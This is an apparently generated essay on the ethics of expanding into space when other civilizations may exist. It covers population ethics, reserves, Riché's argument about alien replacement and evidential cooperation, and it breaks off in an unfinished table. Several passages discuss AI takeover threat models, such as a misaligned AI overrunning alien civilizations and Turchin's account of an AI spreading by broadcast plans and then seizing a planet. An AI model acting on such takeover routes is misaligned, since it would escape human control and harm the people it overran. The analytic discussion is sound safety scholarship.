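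On the total view, reaching a galaxy early is an advantage. If humanity arrives a billion years before anyone else would, it can fill that time with lives that would otherwise never have existed. Starlight that nobody collects is lost, so collecting it takes nothing from latecomers. Using up stored matter does take something from them, because they could have used it later. The total view therefore tends to favour settling a galaxy early, using its starlight, and handing the galaxy over to latecomers if they would make better use of it.

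On the person-affecting view, latecomers have a real but small complaint. Nothing humanity does can change who is born on their planet until the first light or probe from Earth arrives. Everyone alive there on that day would have existed anyway, and they may be worse off because they can't expand. But on the total view, most of the loss is the trillions of lives that people would have lived in the galaxies their civilization never got. The person-affecting view doesn't count this as a loss to those people, because they never exist.

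### Civilizations that never arise

If humanity filled the reachable universe first, it might prevent thousands of civilizations from ever arising. None of their members would ever know.

On the person-affecting view, this wrongs nobody. The difficulty is the non-identity problem, which the philosopher Derek Parfit made famous. Suppose a government adopts a policy that gives people cheap energy now and polluted air in 200 years. The policy also changes where people work and whom they meet, so nobody alive in 200 years would have existed under a cleaner policy. If their lives are worth living, the policy has not made any of them worse off, since without it they would not exist. Most people still think the policy was wrong, but it is hard to say whom it wronged.

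Preventing a civilization from arising is a more extreme case, because there would be no worse-off population at all. The same problem weakens the complaint of the latecomers' descendants. Confinement to one galaxy would affect who meets whom, so after some generations everybody there would owe their existence to it. Anyone who thinks the energy policy was wrong accepts that an act can be wrong without making any particular person worse off. They could also think it wrong to prevent a civilization, but they don't have to, because someone can care how well future people live without caring how many there are.

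Crawford asks when in Earth's past it would have become wrong for aliens to colonize it, given that they would probably have prevented us from evolving, but he leaves the question open. On a person-affecting view that counts only intelligent beings, it became wrong when such beings first lived here. On the total view, there is no sharp threshold. If the hard-steps model is right, nearly all planets with only simple life will never produce a civilization, so colonizing one of them eliminates only a tiny chance of a future civilization. The expected loss grows with each step that life completes.

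As far as anyone knows, no civilization held back from colonizing Earth, and the nearest one may have been too far away. This weakens the argument that humanity owes restraint to later civilizations because it benefited from the restraint of others.

On the total view, a missing civilization is a loss, though not necessarily a net loss. In *The Cosmic Significance of Directed Panspermia*, Sivula (2022) distinguishes three opinions that people who value life may hold about adding more: that more is always better, that each addition matters less than the last, or that additions make no difference. If each addition matters less, then preventing a civilization matters less when the universe is already full of them. Sivula argues that someone unsure which opinion is right has reason to favour more life, because creating life is not bad in itself on any reasonable view.

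However, those lives might be bad. Sandberg and Soryl (2025), in *To seed or not to seed*, warn that new biospheres could lead to astronomical amounts of suffering if sentient life evolves in them. Sivula also considers this a serious objection. Before a civilization appears on a planet, animals may starve or eat one another there for hundreds of millions of years, so anyone who gives great weight to suffering might be glad that humans had used the planet first.

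Rights normally belong to someone, and a species that never evolves has nobody to hold them. Rules made for other reasons could still protect it indirectly. *Is the Solar System a Wilderness or a Construction Site?* (2025) describes a conservationist approach in which humans have obligations to planets and moons themselves, and should leave them as untouched as possible. NASA took some care of this kind at the end of the Galileo mission, when it changed the spacecraft's course to avoid any chance of contaminating Jupiter's moon Europa. A civilization that never disturbed a planet with microbes on it would also spare whatever might evolve from those microbes.

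### The case for staying small

Ćirković contrasts the "empire-state", an advanced civilization that spreads through space without limit, with the "city-state", which stays in its own planetary system, and perhaps a few neighbouring ones, and tries to make the best use of what it has. He thinks advanced civilizations are more likely to be city-states, and that this is also the better choice.

One reason a civilization might not expand is that the urge to do so comes from biology, since natural selection favoured creatures that had many offspring and moved into empty territory. A civilization of digital minds could copy itself at will and would no longer be under that pressure. It would also have plenty of energy at home. Stars convert less than 1 per cent of their mass into usable energy by fusion, and Ćirković says the gravitational field of a dead star offers at least ten times as much.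 He adds that armed forces large enough to conquer other systems could also oppress people at home.

His moral argument depends on the same claim about energy. A civilization that can flourish for cosmic lengths of time in one planetary system can't plead that it had to take another's resources to survive. It could still learn about the rest of the galaxy with tiny sterile probes that observe and take nothing.

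This is a good argument against displacing existing civilizations. It is weaker against settling empty galaxies, because on the total view unnecessary lives are still worth having. The argument about biology is weaker too. It may explain why most digital minds would lose interest in territory, but as Hanson and colleagues point out, a few exceptions could fill most of the universe.

The usual argument against restraint rests on those exceptions. It holds that a civilization that limits itself leaves its space to others with fewer scruples. In the 2019 simulation, other expanding civilizations would take nearly two-thirds of the galaxies that humanity left. They might treat existing civilizations and living planets much worse than humans would. *Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Extra-Terrestrial Intelligence* (Turchin, 2018) adds self-defence as a motive. If an AI from Earth had already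 used up the resources in its part of the galaxy, a hostile AI arriving from elsewhere would find nothing there to copy itself with.

The reply depends on latecomers being worse than us, but all we know about them from the models is that they expand, as we would too. Many conquerors on Earth have also justified themselves by saying that a rival would have behaved worse. Even if the reply is correct, it only supports holding the space. A civilization could claim a galaxy and keep others out while leaving every planet with life alone.

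A civilization that held back would not lose space to others if someone enforced restraint on everyone. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) recounts a warning by Carl Sagan and William Newman that self-copying probes without limits could become a dangerous infection of the galaxy, so advanced civilizations may avoid building them. *There's No Place Like Home (in Our Own Solar System)* (2020) describes a hypothetical galactic law of "stay still". A network of probes would watch for civilizations that spread like a virus, and colonizing even one other star might be grounds for destroying the offender.

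Nobody has seen any sign of such a law. Enforcing it would require machines throughout the galaxy, so the enforcers would have to expand themselves. And killing billions of people because a few of them settled the next star would be a far worse wrong than most of the displacement the law would prevent.

### Leaving reserves and bargaining at borders

A civilization could expand but leave part of space alone. In the most precise proposal of this kind, *How much of the Solar System should we leave as Wilderness?*, Elvis and Milligan (2019) argue that as long as economic growth is exponential, humanity should use no more than one-eighth of the Solar System's exploitable material and leave the rest as wilderness. One-eighth of the iron in the asteroid belt alone would still be more than a million times the iron in all of Earth's ore reserves.

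They chose an eighth because it is three doublings away from the whole (1/8, 1/4, 1/2, 1). If the use of material grows by 3.5 per cent a year, it doubles every 20 years. At that rate, the space economy would reach the limit after about 400 years and run out of material 60 years later. They propose setting the limit early, before powerful interests emerge that would resist it.

Their concern is for future humans, not aliens, and the arithmetic changes on a larger scale. The volume of a civilization that expands in all directions at a fixed speed grows with the cube of time, not exponentially. Ignoring cosmic expansion, it reaches an eighth of its final volume halfway through its expansion, since (1/2)³ = 1/8. If filling its region takes a billion years, it still has 500 million years left at that point. That is enough time to stop, so a reserve between galaxies would need some other justification,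 such as fairness to civilizations that come later.

Leaving space empty also has drawbacks. Suppose humanity left empty seven-eighths of the five galaxies in every 100 that it could reach first in the 2019 simulation, or about 4.4. Latecomers would eventually use 2.8 of these, and nobody would ever use the other 1.6. On the total view, those 1.6 galaxies would be pure waste. Humanity also could not choose who benefits, because an unguarded reserve would go to whichever civilization arrived first, and that civilization might leave nothing for the next.

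What humanity should reserve depends on whom the reserve is for. Civilizations that have yet to evolve need living planets, but latecomers need whole regions they can reach. Elvis and Milligan don't require setting aside seven-eighths of every object, so a civilization could give priority to what matters most. They also describe a proposal for "planetary parks" on Mars, where visitors would have to leave no waste, keep to fixed routes and sterilize the outside of their suits and vehicles. Such rules could protect a planet where life had only just begun. But governments enforce park rules on Earth, and there may be nobody to enforce them between galaxies.

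Civilizations that meet could also bargain over the border. War would destroy some of what they were fighting over, so both might do better by dividing the space. Robin Hanson expects a long era of contact after such meetings. In *What Is At Stake?* on Overcoming Bias, he argues that humanity controls its descendants' lives for roughly a billion years, and after that can only influence a mix of many alien cultures. He thinks we should try to become worthy of imitation by then. He also mentions forcing others to imitate us, which a latecomer might reasonably see as another kind of displacement.

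Bargaining helps only those who have something to offer. Baum remarks that we should not count on trading with advanced aliens, just as chickens cannot count on trading with us. A latecomer with its own probes could negotiate, but a species that had just invented farming could not, and civilizations that never arise have no one to negotiate for them. To protect those that cannot bargain, humanity would have to bind itself before launching its probes, since a probe 100 million light years away could not get an answer from Earth for 200 million years. It could, for example, build the probes to stop at any inhabited system and to hand over a certain number of galaxies to any civilization that later emerges.

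### A misaligned AI as a danger to others

All these compromises assume that humans, or an AI that shares their values, control the expansion. A misaligned AI might expand without these limits, and civilizations that had no say in its creation would suffer the results. Turchin uses "a-risk" for events in which humans cause the extinction of aliens or prevent them from appearing. His main examples are an AI that spreads from Earth in all directions and a physics experiment that accidentally triggers vacuum decay, a collapse of space into a lower-energy state that would spread and destroy everything it reached. He considers vacuum decay morally worse than human extinction because it would kill many more sentient beings.

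How many civilizations an AI would overrun depends on how crowded the universe is. If it is as crowded as in the 2019 simulation, other expanding civilizations would already hold most galaxies and could probably defend themselves. The victims would mostly be young civilizations in the remaining galaxies and civilizations that arise later. If nobody else expands, everyone in the reachable universe would be vulnerable to the AI. So the danger to others is greatest if civilizations are fairly common but don't expand, as Ćirković expects.

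This danger matters for the argument in Tabarrok's *Parfit + Singer + Aliens = ?* (2022) that human extinction would be a much smaller loss to the universe if we discovered aliens nearby, because another civilization would fill the gap. He concludes that people who care about the far future should then be more willing to accept technologies, including AI, that could either destroy us or bring great benefits. A commenter on the essay objects that a misaligned superintelligence would spread beyond Earth and threaten every alien in its path. If so, it would leave no gap for others to fill, and aliens nearby would be a reason for more caution with AI, even if they are a reason for less concern about other causes of extinction.

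On a rights view, the lack of consent makes this worse. People who build a dangerous AI hope to gain from it, and some of the people they endanger may be able to vote or protest. A civilization in another galaxy can't do either, and would probably gain nothing if the project went well. The person-affecting view also condemns overrunning existing civilizations. On the total view, the size of the harm depends on what the AI does with the space, and would be enormous if it replaced billions of good lives with something worthless.

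A misaligned AI might not try to expand, and there may be nobody within its reach. But preventing misaligned AI would also protect humans, so this argument adds to a reason people already have, without requiring them to give anything up for aliens.

### Broadcasting a warning

One proposal is to warn aliens by radio while humans still control the transmitters. The message would explain that Earth may soon produce a hostile superintelligence. It would advise listeners not to run a program or build a machine from instructions sent by Earth until they had somehow verified that no such AI was in charge.

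The proposal focuses on instructions because an AI could spread by radio faster than by probe. Turchin describes how an alien AI might reach Earth this way. It would send a signal to attract attention, lessons in its language, a promise of advanced technology, and plans for a simple computer with an AI program to run on it. Once people had built the computer, the AI could take over Earth and use it to send the message onward. An AI from Earth could do the same to other civilizations.

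Supporters hope a warning would help humans too. If it made expansion harder, an AI would have less to gain from seizing power. The warning could also ask listeners to treat an AI well only if the AI had treated its creators well, which would give it a selfish reason to spare us. These benefits don't require anyone to receive the warning, as long as the AI believes somebody might.

There are serious doubts about whether a warning would work. Existing transmitters are weak over such distances, and nobody knows where to point them. Supporters suggest the Andromeda galaxy, about 2.5 million light years away, which has a vast number of stars in one small patch of sky. If the AI launched probes at 99 per cent of the speed of light just as humans sent the warning, the probes would arrive roughly 25,000 years after it, which might be long enough to prepare. But a malicious signal would travel as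 fast as the warning. If the AI began transmitting ten years after humans did, its victims would have only ten years' notice. The AI could probably also build much more powerful transmitters than ours.

Few civilizations could benefit from the warning. Turchin thinks a species is vulnerable to such a signal only between inventing computers and building its own AI, a period he expects to last about half a century for humanity. The warning would have to reach another species during that period. A more advanced civilization would presumably know the danger already, and a less advanced one would have no receiver.

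A broadcast could also be dangerous. Baum advises against sending powerful, long-lasting messages into space until researchers have studied the likely consequences, because contact could be very good or very bad and nobody can recall a signal. He is not worried about weak, brief messages, which blend in with the radio and television signals that already leak from Earth. But aliens are unlikely to notice weak messages, so a warning strong enough to be useful would be the kind he advises against.

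Supporters answer that any civilization able to hurt us probably knows about Earth already, since its atmosphere has shown signs of life for hundreds of millions of years. Turchin makes a similar point, and he considers sending messages less risky than listening for them. Baum's advice to wait assumes that nothing is urgent, but supporters who expect an AI to seize the transmitters within a few years would dispute that. They still accept that a warning would achieve far less than not building such an AI.

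## Whether other civilizations would make up for our absence

If humanity died out before leaving Earth, the later civilizations it might otherwise have displaced could take its place. Maxime Riché developed this idea into a detailed argument about priorities in a 2025 series of essays, which begins with *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations*. He writes for impartial longtermists, people who give great weight to the far future and count value equally no matter who enjoys it.

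His argument starts with the saturation hypothesis, that spacefaring civilizations will claim most cosmic resources whether or not humanity founds one. He offers this as advice about which kind of universe to plan for, so it depends on weights like those in Cook's model. He adds the similarity hypothesis, that other spacefaring civilizations would produce about as much value per unit of resources as ours would.

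If both hypotheses are true, the universe turns out about equally well whether or not humanity spreads into space. But humanity can still change how good its own civilization will be if it does spread. Riché concludes that, for the far future, preventing extinction by nuclear war or an engineered pandemic matters much less than making sure a surviving civilization's AI is aligned. He adds that people still have ordinary reasons to prevent these disasters for the sake of those alive now.

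### Why copies of us change the estimate

Riché's best guess is that others would recover 84 per cent of the resources humanity would have used. He got this figure by measuring areas on one of Cook's published graphs. His conservative estimate of 64 per cent comes from the 2019 simulation in which others eventually use 3.2 of the five galaxies that humanity would have reached first.

Both figures assume that a person should count the choices of her exact copies, who live in distant parts of the universe and make the same decisions because they are identical to her down to the last particle. The saturation hypothesis is mostly false under what Riché calls pure causal decision theory (CDT), which ignores the copies. The recovered share is then probably below 1 per cent using the 2019 simulation's starting assumptions and below 50 per cent using Cook's.

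An example with invented numbers shows why the copies matter so much. Suppose that two kinds of universe are equally likely, and compare a region of the same size in each:

- In the empty universe, the region contains one civilization exactly like ours. It can settle 100 galaxies that nobody else would ever use.
- In the crowded universe, the region contains 1,000 civilizations exactly like ours. Each can settle five galaxies, and others would take 4.5 of these if it died out.

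A person who counts only her own civilization expects it to get 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 5 = 52.5 galaxies. Others would recover an average of 0.5 × 4.5 = 2.25 of these, or about 4 per cent. If she follows evidential decision theory (EDT) and counts her copies too, the expected total is 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 5,000 = 2,550 galaxies, of which others would recover 2,250, or 88 per cent. The share rises because far more now depends on her choice in the crowded universe, even though she considers that universe no more likely than before.

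Anyone who accepts the self-indication assumption (SIA) reaches the same 88 per cent without EDT, because SIA makes the crowded universe 1,000 times as likely as the empty one. Riché's pure CDT case leaves out this adjustment too. To escape his conclusion, a critic therefore has to reject both EDT and SIA.

Riché thinks exact copies exist if the universe is infinite, but not if it is finite and its starting conditions could vary continuously. He suggests that people undecided between CDT and EDT add up what is at stake under each theory. EDT then dominates, because a vast number of copies count under EDT and only one person counts under CDT. He admits that this isn't fully rigorous. It has the same structure as Pascal's mugging, since a theory under which one had enough influence would dominate however little one believed it.

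Careful thinkers disagree about whether other civilizations exist that could make up for our absence. *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* quotes a 2023 exchange in which the philosopher Will MacAskill said one could reasonably put the chance that aliens would settle our part of space at 90 per cent. Toby Ord replied that he thought we were more likely to be alone in the region we can affect.

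### What extinction would lose

Let *R* be the resources humanity would have used, *v*<sub>h</sub> the value it would have produced per unit, *s* the share that others would recover, and *v*<sub>o</sub> the value they would produce per unit. The loss from extinction is then

$$L = R\,(v_h - s\,v_o).$$

The table sets the value of humanity's own future at 100 and gives the loss for different assumptions about the others.

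| Value others produce per unit | Loss if they recover 84% | Loss if they recover 64% |
|---|---|---|
| Equal to ours | 16 | 36 |
| Half of ours | 58 | 68 |
| None | 100 | 100 |
| Harmful, half as bad as ours is good | 142 | 132 |

At 84 per cent recovery, halving the others' value more than triples the loss, from 16 to 58 per cent. Lowering the recovered share to 64 per cent instead raises the loss to only 36 per cent. The result therefore depends at least as much on what other civilizations are like as on how many there are, although researchers have put far more work into estimating their number. If others produced 19 per cent more value than we would, extinction would cause no long-run loss (1/0.84 = 1.19). The formula counts only the long-run use of space, so the deaths of everyone on Earth would be an additional and certain loss.

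The recovered share could be higher than 84 per cent, because Earth might produce another civilization. Riché points out that the planet should stay habitable for another one to two billion years. If a new intelligent species evolved in that time and spread into space, humanity's extinction would only have delayed expansion from Earth. This possibility doesn't depend on copies or on life existing elsewhere.

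MacAskill thought in 2023 that one could reasonably put the chance of such a successor at 90 per cent. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen was much more doubtful in a written debate in March 2025 (Tremlett, 2025, *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests*). He found it plausible that evolution rarely produces a culture that accumulates technology as ours does, and that other species would therefore be unlikely to develop one if humans died out.

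However, some resources decay while unused. Riché guesses that others could reach a galaxy from 0 to 40 billion years after humanity would have. Stars like the Sun would burn out during the longest delays, though red dwarfs would not. He estimates an average loss of 6 per cent, which lowers the recovered share from 84 to 79 per cent.

His figure is so low partly because he gives a 50 per cent chance that the main resource will be dark energy, dark matter or loose hydrogen and helium, all of which decay slowly or not at all. Nobody knows how to get power from dark energy or dark matter. If stars were the only useful source, the same method would give a loss of 12 per cent and a recovered share of about 74 per cent. That is a modest correction, so decay alone doesn't refute the saturation hypothesis.

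The formula also assumes that every extra galaxy is worth as much as the last. In the debate, MacAskill described a flourishing society that never leaves the Solar System and lasts until the Sun dies in about five billion years. If there is an upper limit to how good things can be, he thinks such a society might already be more than halfway to it.

If that limit applies to the universe as a whole, other civilizations may already come close to it, in which case humanity's extinction would remove almost no value. If it applies to each civilization separately, our extinction would remove nearly the full value of one civilization. Other civilizations could not make up for that loss by settling the galaxies we would have used, because extra galaxies would add little to their own value.

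### Why the cause of extinction matters

Other civilizations can settle galaxies in our place only if nobody else from Earth holds them. That would be true after a pandemic that wiped out humanity, but perhaps not after an AI takeover. *Alien colonization of Earth’s impact the the relative importance* therefore argues that, if alien values overlap somewhat with ours, people should put more effort into preventing an AI takeover than into preventing disasters that would leave those galaxies empty.

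A commenter on that essay estimates that preventing the takeover is about three times as good as preventing an extinction that leaves space free, assuming that aliens are as valuable as humans, the AI's future is worth nothing, and whoever reaches a galaxy first can defend it. The estimate uses a recovery figure of 70 per cent, rounded from the 2019 simulation. With Riché's 84 per cent, the takeover loses 100 per cent of the value and the pandemic loses 16 per cent, so the ratio is about six. If aliens produce only half as much value as we would, the ratio falls to 1.7.

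Brauner and Grosse-Holz, in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, also expect a misaligned AI would probably colonize space. Another commenter on the same essay was less sure, arguing that a single superintelligence with its own goals would be a serious obstacle to aliens, but that AI could also ruin humanity in ways that leave nothing behind to expand into space. The commenter would not put more than 90 per cent confidence in any prediction about the aftermath.

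Riché describes how an AI could kill humanity and then fail to expand. Killing everyone requires fewer abilities than also surviving afterward without human help. An AI may be able to do enough intellectual work to cause a catastrophe before machines can run the mines and power stations it depends on.

Riché illustrates what all this means for priorities with a simple model. On his more optimistic numbers, out of 100 possible futures:

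- humanity spreads into space with an aligned AI in 50, each worth 1;
- a misaligned AI takes over and spreads in 25, each worth 0;
- nobody from Earth spreads in the other 25.

He estimates that other civilizations would replace about 75 per cent of the expected value of an expansion from Earth. Such an expansion is worth two-thirds on average, since 50 of the 75 expansions go well. A future without an expansion from Earth is therefore worth 0.75 × 2/3 = 0.5.

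Suppose a project prevents extinction in nine of the last 25 futures, and the usual two-thirds of those nine turn out well. If space would otherwise have stayed empty, the project gains the value of six good futures. On Riché's estimate, it gains only 6 − 9 × 0.5 = 1.5, because other civilizations would have produced half the value of a good future in each of the nine anyway. A project that aligned the AI in nine of the 25 bad futures would gain nine in either case.

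A third project might leave the AI misaligned in nine futures but stop it from spreading. That would achieve nothing in an otherwise empty universe, but on Riché's estimate it would gain 4.5. He suggests giving early AI systems an active preference against colonizing space, which humans could remove later if the systems still accepted correction. Researchers would have to make that preference survive in an AI whose other values they had failed to set, and Riché doesn't show how to do this.

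The model also implies that a project would make the universe worse if fewer than half of the futures it saved turned out well. Riché names research on controlling misaligned AI as a possible example, because it might hold back weak systems that could kill us but not spread, only for stronger ones to do both later. He thinks the value of such work is unlikely to turn negative. The estimate behind this worry also depends on how many other civilizations there are, how good they are, and how often humans would succeed at alignment. All three are uncertain, so the estimate is a very weak basis for giving up any protection against AI.

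### Whether others would do as well as we would

Riché's case for similarity starts from mediocrity, the principle that we should assume we are typical until we learn otherwise. We have only one example of a civilization and don't know how being human affects what a civilization does over billions of years. He argues that this uncertainty makes the expected values of human and other civilizations similar, because any prediction that humans would do much better or worse is too weak to change the estimates much.

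He also appeals to selection. Very few species ever become able to colonize space, and those that do may have faced similar pressures, which would make them more alike. He guesses, speculatively, that other civilizations would produce 95 to 99 per cent as much value per unit as ours. His model uses 90 per cent to be cautious, which gives a combined figure of about 75 per cent (0.84 × 0.90). He puts an 80 per cent chance on the true ratio being between a quarter and double.

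Selection is probably better evidence of what spacefaring species can do than of what they value. *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* quotes the researcher Brian Tomasik on this. Simon Knutsson had suggested to him that any species that colonizes space must be good at cooperating, and so may be more peaceful than we are. Tomasik replied that a species could also keep order through authoritarian rule, or through loyalty to a group that cares nothing for outsiders.

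Tomasik thinks a replacement species would probably be less compassionate than humans, since humans value compassion highly and another species probably values something else more. But he also thinks humans could do more harm, because minds modelled on ours may be more capable of what we would recognise as suffering. Anthony DiGiovanni, whom the same essay quotes, sees mixed evidence in human history. People have extended moral concern from their own tribe to all humans and partly to animals, but they have also committed genocide and built factory farms.

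Brauner and Grosse-Holz offer a more general reason to prefer humans. The values we would hold after careful reflection probably depend partly on human culture and the human brain, so our descendants are more likely to share them than aliens are. This is a good reason if value depends on what people care about, but a weaker one if moral truth is the same for everyone, because aliens could discover it too.

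They point out that this preference can give even pessimists a reason to prevent extinction. If someone thinks a human future in space would be bad, with a value of −1 per unit, and an alien one twice as bad, then extinction would replace −1 with 0.84 × −2 = −1.68, so she should want humanity to survive.

The AI researcher Nate Soares compared aliens and misaligned AI in *Superintelligent AI is necessary for an amazing future, but far from sufficient* (2022), which Rob Bensinger expanded from an earlier draft and their conversations. Soares gave odds for how things would turn out if a random alien species that had solved its own alignment problem arrived tomorrow and took over all the space we could reach. He also gave odds for what a misaligned AI from Earth would do with the same space. The table converts his odds to percentages.

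| Outcome | Aliens with superintelligence | Misaligned AI from Earth |
|---|---|---|
| At least 95% of the possible value | 1 | under 0.5 |
| Less than that, but at least as good as space full of glorious human civilizations | 1 | under 0.5 |
| At least as good as space full of fairly happy present-day lives | 43 | under 0.5 |
| Worse than that but no worse than empty space, with much conscious experience | 22 | 10 |
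| The same, with little or no conscious experience | 27 | 90 |
| Worse than empty space | 5 | under 0.5 |
| About as bad as physically possible | under 0.5 | under 0.5 |

Soares calls these numbers "very rough, unstable, and off-the-cuff", and they don't come from a model. He ranks aliens above misaligned AI because evolution shaped both them and us, so they probably care about at least some things we would recognise. An AI built with current methods would share much less with us. Some aliens might be cruel, but he thinks this is fairly rare.

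He expects little from aliens partly because they may not be conscious. If his understanding of consciousness is roughly right, he gives only a one in three or one in four chance that many advanced species are. He thinks our kind of awareness may be an accident of human evolution that an intelligent species could do without. In the 2025 debate, by contrast, MacAskill gave at least an 80 per cent chance that there would be many conscious AIs after an AI takeover. If MacAskill is right, the future under a misaligned AI is harder to dismiss as empty, though it could be better or worse than an empty one.

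Soares's estimates support Riché's view that a misaligned AI would be a worse successor than aliens, but not the similarity hypothesis. He thinks an alien future would probably be better than nothing, but orders of magnitude worse than one run by humans, even without superintelligence. He rejects the idea that we could destroy ourselves and leave the universe to aliens. In his table, aliens have a fair chance of a good future, but he believes the best futures would be vastly better than merely good ones.

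However, Soares compares aliens with humans who have succeeded at alignment, whereas Riché compares the average alien civilization with the average human one, including the failures. Soares is pessimistic about human success at alignment, but guesses that only a third of advanced alien species destroy themselves with misaligned AI.

Suppose humans have a 5 per cent chance of succeeding at alignment, aliens have a two-thirds chance, and failures fill space with something worthless. With 84 per cent recovery, human extinction would lose no expected value in the long run if a successful alien future were worth about 9 per cent of a successful human one (0.05 / (0.84 × 2/3) = 0.09). Even a large advantage for human values could therefore disappear if humans were much worse than aliens at alignment. If a successful alien future were worth only 1 per cent of a human one, however, extinction would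 still destroy nearly 90 per cent of the expected value of our future.

Robin Hanson assumes that members of other civilizations will have lives worth living. In "What Is At Stake?" on Overcoming Bias, he objects to the common belief that all future value depends on people alive today. He is confident that the universe will be full of complex creatures who choose to live, whatever humans do. He sees this as a reason to "relax a bit", although an astronomical amount of value still depends on us.

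Choosing to live is only modest evidence of value, since it doesn't cover creatures that a civilization keeps without giving them a choice. Hanson also cares whether humans go extinct, because humanity can become a model for other civilizations only if it survives long enough to meet them.

### The exchange in the 2025 symposium

Riché put both hypotheses to the panel that Tremlett had invited. The discussion was part of *Existential Choices Debate Week*, in which Effective Altruism Forum users debated whether it is better to work on preventing extinction or on improving the futures in which we survive. In that debate, extinction meant the end of all intelligent life that began on Earth. MacAskill pointed out that an AI takeover that killed every human would not count as extinction in this sense, because the AI would remain. Most alignment work therefore belonged on the "improving the future"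 side.

Tyler John, an AI researcher and grantmaker, answered Riché first. He found the saturation hypothesis plausible if there is anyone else in the region we can affect, but the similarity hypothesis implausible. He can somewhat influence what humans do in the future, but not what aliens do. He also thinks the best futures are far better than middling ones, so being able to steer the future matters a great deal.

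Riché replied that the similarity hypothesis is about how much value each civilization can be expected to produce, not about who controls it. John answered that he hadn't misunderstood. He said the human future could go many ways, and he could help choose among them.

The formula can include John's point. If people can steer humanity's future to be 50 per cent better than the average alien one, the loss from extinction at 84 per cent recovery rises from 16 to 66 (150 − 84). But aliens can steer their own futures too, and the average value of an alien civilization already reflects how well they do it. So the objection works only if humans would steer better than most aliens, or would aim at something that John values and aliens do not.

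John also asked whether letting aliens take over was much different from releasing a misaligned AI. Riché answered that alien civilizations and ours are like draws from the same pool, because each has a chance of aligning its AI with good values. A misaligned AI is by definition a case where that has failed, so he argued that we should not expect it to do as well as the average civilization, and he considers releasing one strongly negative.

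MacAskill was more sympathetic. He hadn't yet read Riché's essays, he said, but the same consideration had for some time been one of his reasons for favouring work on improving the future over work on preventing total extinction. He suggested it would reduce the value of preventing extinction by at most a factor of ten. Riché agreed with that limit unless we learned that another civilization would soon arise on Earth, or that intelligent life is much more common than his best guess implies. A tenth of an astronomical value could still justify a great deal of effort.

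MacAskill doubted that anyone could fully accept mediocrity while believing that people can change how good the future will be. If our civilization has a value *V* by default, but collective effort could raise it or careless choices could lower it, then it seems arbitrary to assume that the average alien civilization also has value *V*. He thought we should instead ask whether our prospects are better or worse than those of a randomly chosen civilization, and that we should be able to find reasons for an answer.

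Riché replied that this hardly matters if the possible values differ by less than about 1 per cent. He thought the differences would become large only once people were much more certain about the effects of their actions, as they might be when choosing the values of the first superintelligence.

That reply is hard to reconcile with his own conclusion. He wants people to prioritize alignment because it could make a surviving civilization much better, and in his model an aligned future is worth 1 and a misaligned one is worth 0. If people can greatly improve humanity's chances of alignment, then a civilization that makes the effort is better than average, and its extinction would lose more than 16. If they can't, preventing extinction is still a poor use of effort by his reckoning, but so is the alignment work he recommends instead.

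## Cooperation with distant civilizations that decide as we do

Riché counts the choices of a person's exact copies, who want what that person wants. Evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) applies similar reasoning to distant agents who decide much as we do but want different things. If we promote their values, that is evidence that they are promoting ours, although neither side will ever see what the other did. Walkers who stock mountain huts for strangers cooperate in this way.

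Oesterheld introduced evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017). He built on Douglas Hofstadter's "superrationality", which means cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma because a sufficiently similar opponent will probably cooperate too. Only a handful of people have developed ECL since. The Center on Long-Term Risk lists much of their work in its *Overview* and says there that ECL is not currently one of its research priorities.

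### What has to be true

The argument needs a very large world with many agents. Nguyen and Aldred (2024), in *Cooperating with aliens and AGIs*, rely on some of the same possibilities as Bostrom does for his cosmic host, such as infinite space and the branches of many-worlds quantum physics. But in an infinite world, cooperation seems to achieve nothing, because if infinitely many agents choose as we do, their total gain is infinite whether each gains one dollar or ten. In *Evidential cooperation in large worlds*, their companion list of answers to objections, Nguyen and Aldred mention several theories of infinite ethics that avoid this result, but concede that none is fully satisfactory.

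Some of these agents must also make choices that correlate with ours. Nguyen and Aldred start with an exact copy of you, then consider a copy who differs only in shoe colour and would almost certainly choose as you do. The correlation weakens as the differences become more important. They call its strength "acausal influence", meaning how much more likely another agent is to cooperate if you do. They expect some correlation even with aliens, because successful agents probably come to reason in similar ways.

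Cooperation also requires that we care about what happens in places we can never affect. Finnveden, in *Implications of ECL* (2023), calls such values "universe-wide". Someone who wants less suffering, wherever it occurs, gains when a distant civilization prevents some, while someone who cares only about her own family gains nothing.

Finally, there must be gains from trade. Nguyen and Aldred borrow an example from the AI researcher Richard Ngo. One society values individual happiness above everything, and its members are often solitary. Another puts meaningful relationships first, and its members often suffer for love. Each could do a great deal for the other's values while giving up little of what it values itself. If the leaders met, they would agree to spend a tenth of their time on each other's aims, and according to ECL, they have reason to do so even if they never meet.

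### How strong the correlation must be

Finnveden's *Asymmetric ECL* works through small deals, such as one in which Alice and Bob can each pay $1 to give the other $3, and neither sees the other's choice before making their own. Suppose Bob is 50 percentage points more likely to pay if Alice pays. She then expects to gain 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50 by paying, so by her own values she should pay. She would break even at about 33 points and expect to lose $0.70 at 10 points.

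Ten points may already be generous for an alien mind, so ECL would rarely recommend anything if we had only one partner. Having many partners changes the answer. Suppose that a million civilizations share our values and another million share a different set. Each can give up one unit of what it values to produce three units of what the other group values. If we give, that is evidence about both groups. Say that it makes each civilization with our values 20 points more likely to give, and each of the others 10 points more likely. Then:

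- our values lose 0.2 × 1,000,000 × 1 = 200,000 units, because civilizations that share them are giving too;
- our values gain 0.1 × 1,000,000 × 3 = 300,000 units from the other group.

Giving is now better by our own lights, even though 10 points was far too little with a single partner. The one unit we give up ourselves hardly matters to the total. When the two groups are the same size, giving is worthwhile if

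$$c_{\text{other}} \times g > c_{\text{same}} \times l,$$

where *l* is what each giver's values lose, *g* is what the recipient's values gain, and the two *c* terms are our acausal influence on agents with other values and on agents with our own. In this case *c*<sub>other</sub> must be above 6.7 points, a third of *c*<sub>same</sub>. If both were a hundred times smaller, our values would lose 2,000 units and gain 3,000, so the advice would be the same. Only the ratio matters, as long as the world is large enough.

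Nguyen and Aldred use a more varied model, with a million agents and 100 value systems that have 10,000 supporters each. An agent can keep $1 for her own values or produce $3 and divide it equally among all 100 value systems, giving each three cents. Whichever she chooses, each agent who shares her values becomes 0.2 points more likely to choose the same, and every other agent becomes 0.1 points more likely to do so.

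| Where the money for her values comes from | If she keeps $1 | If she shares $3 |
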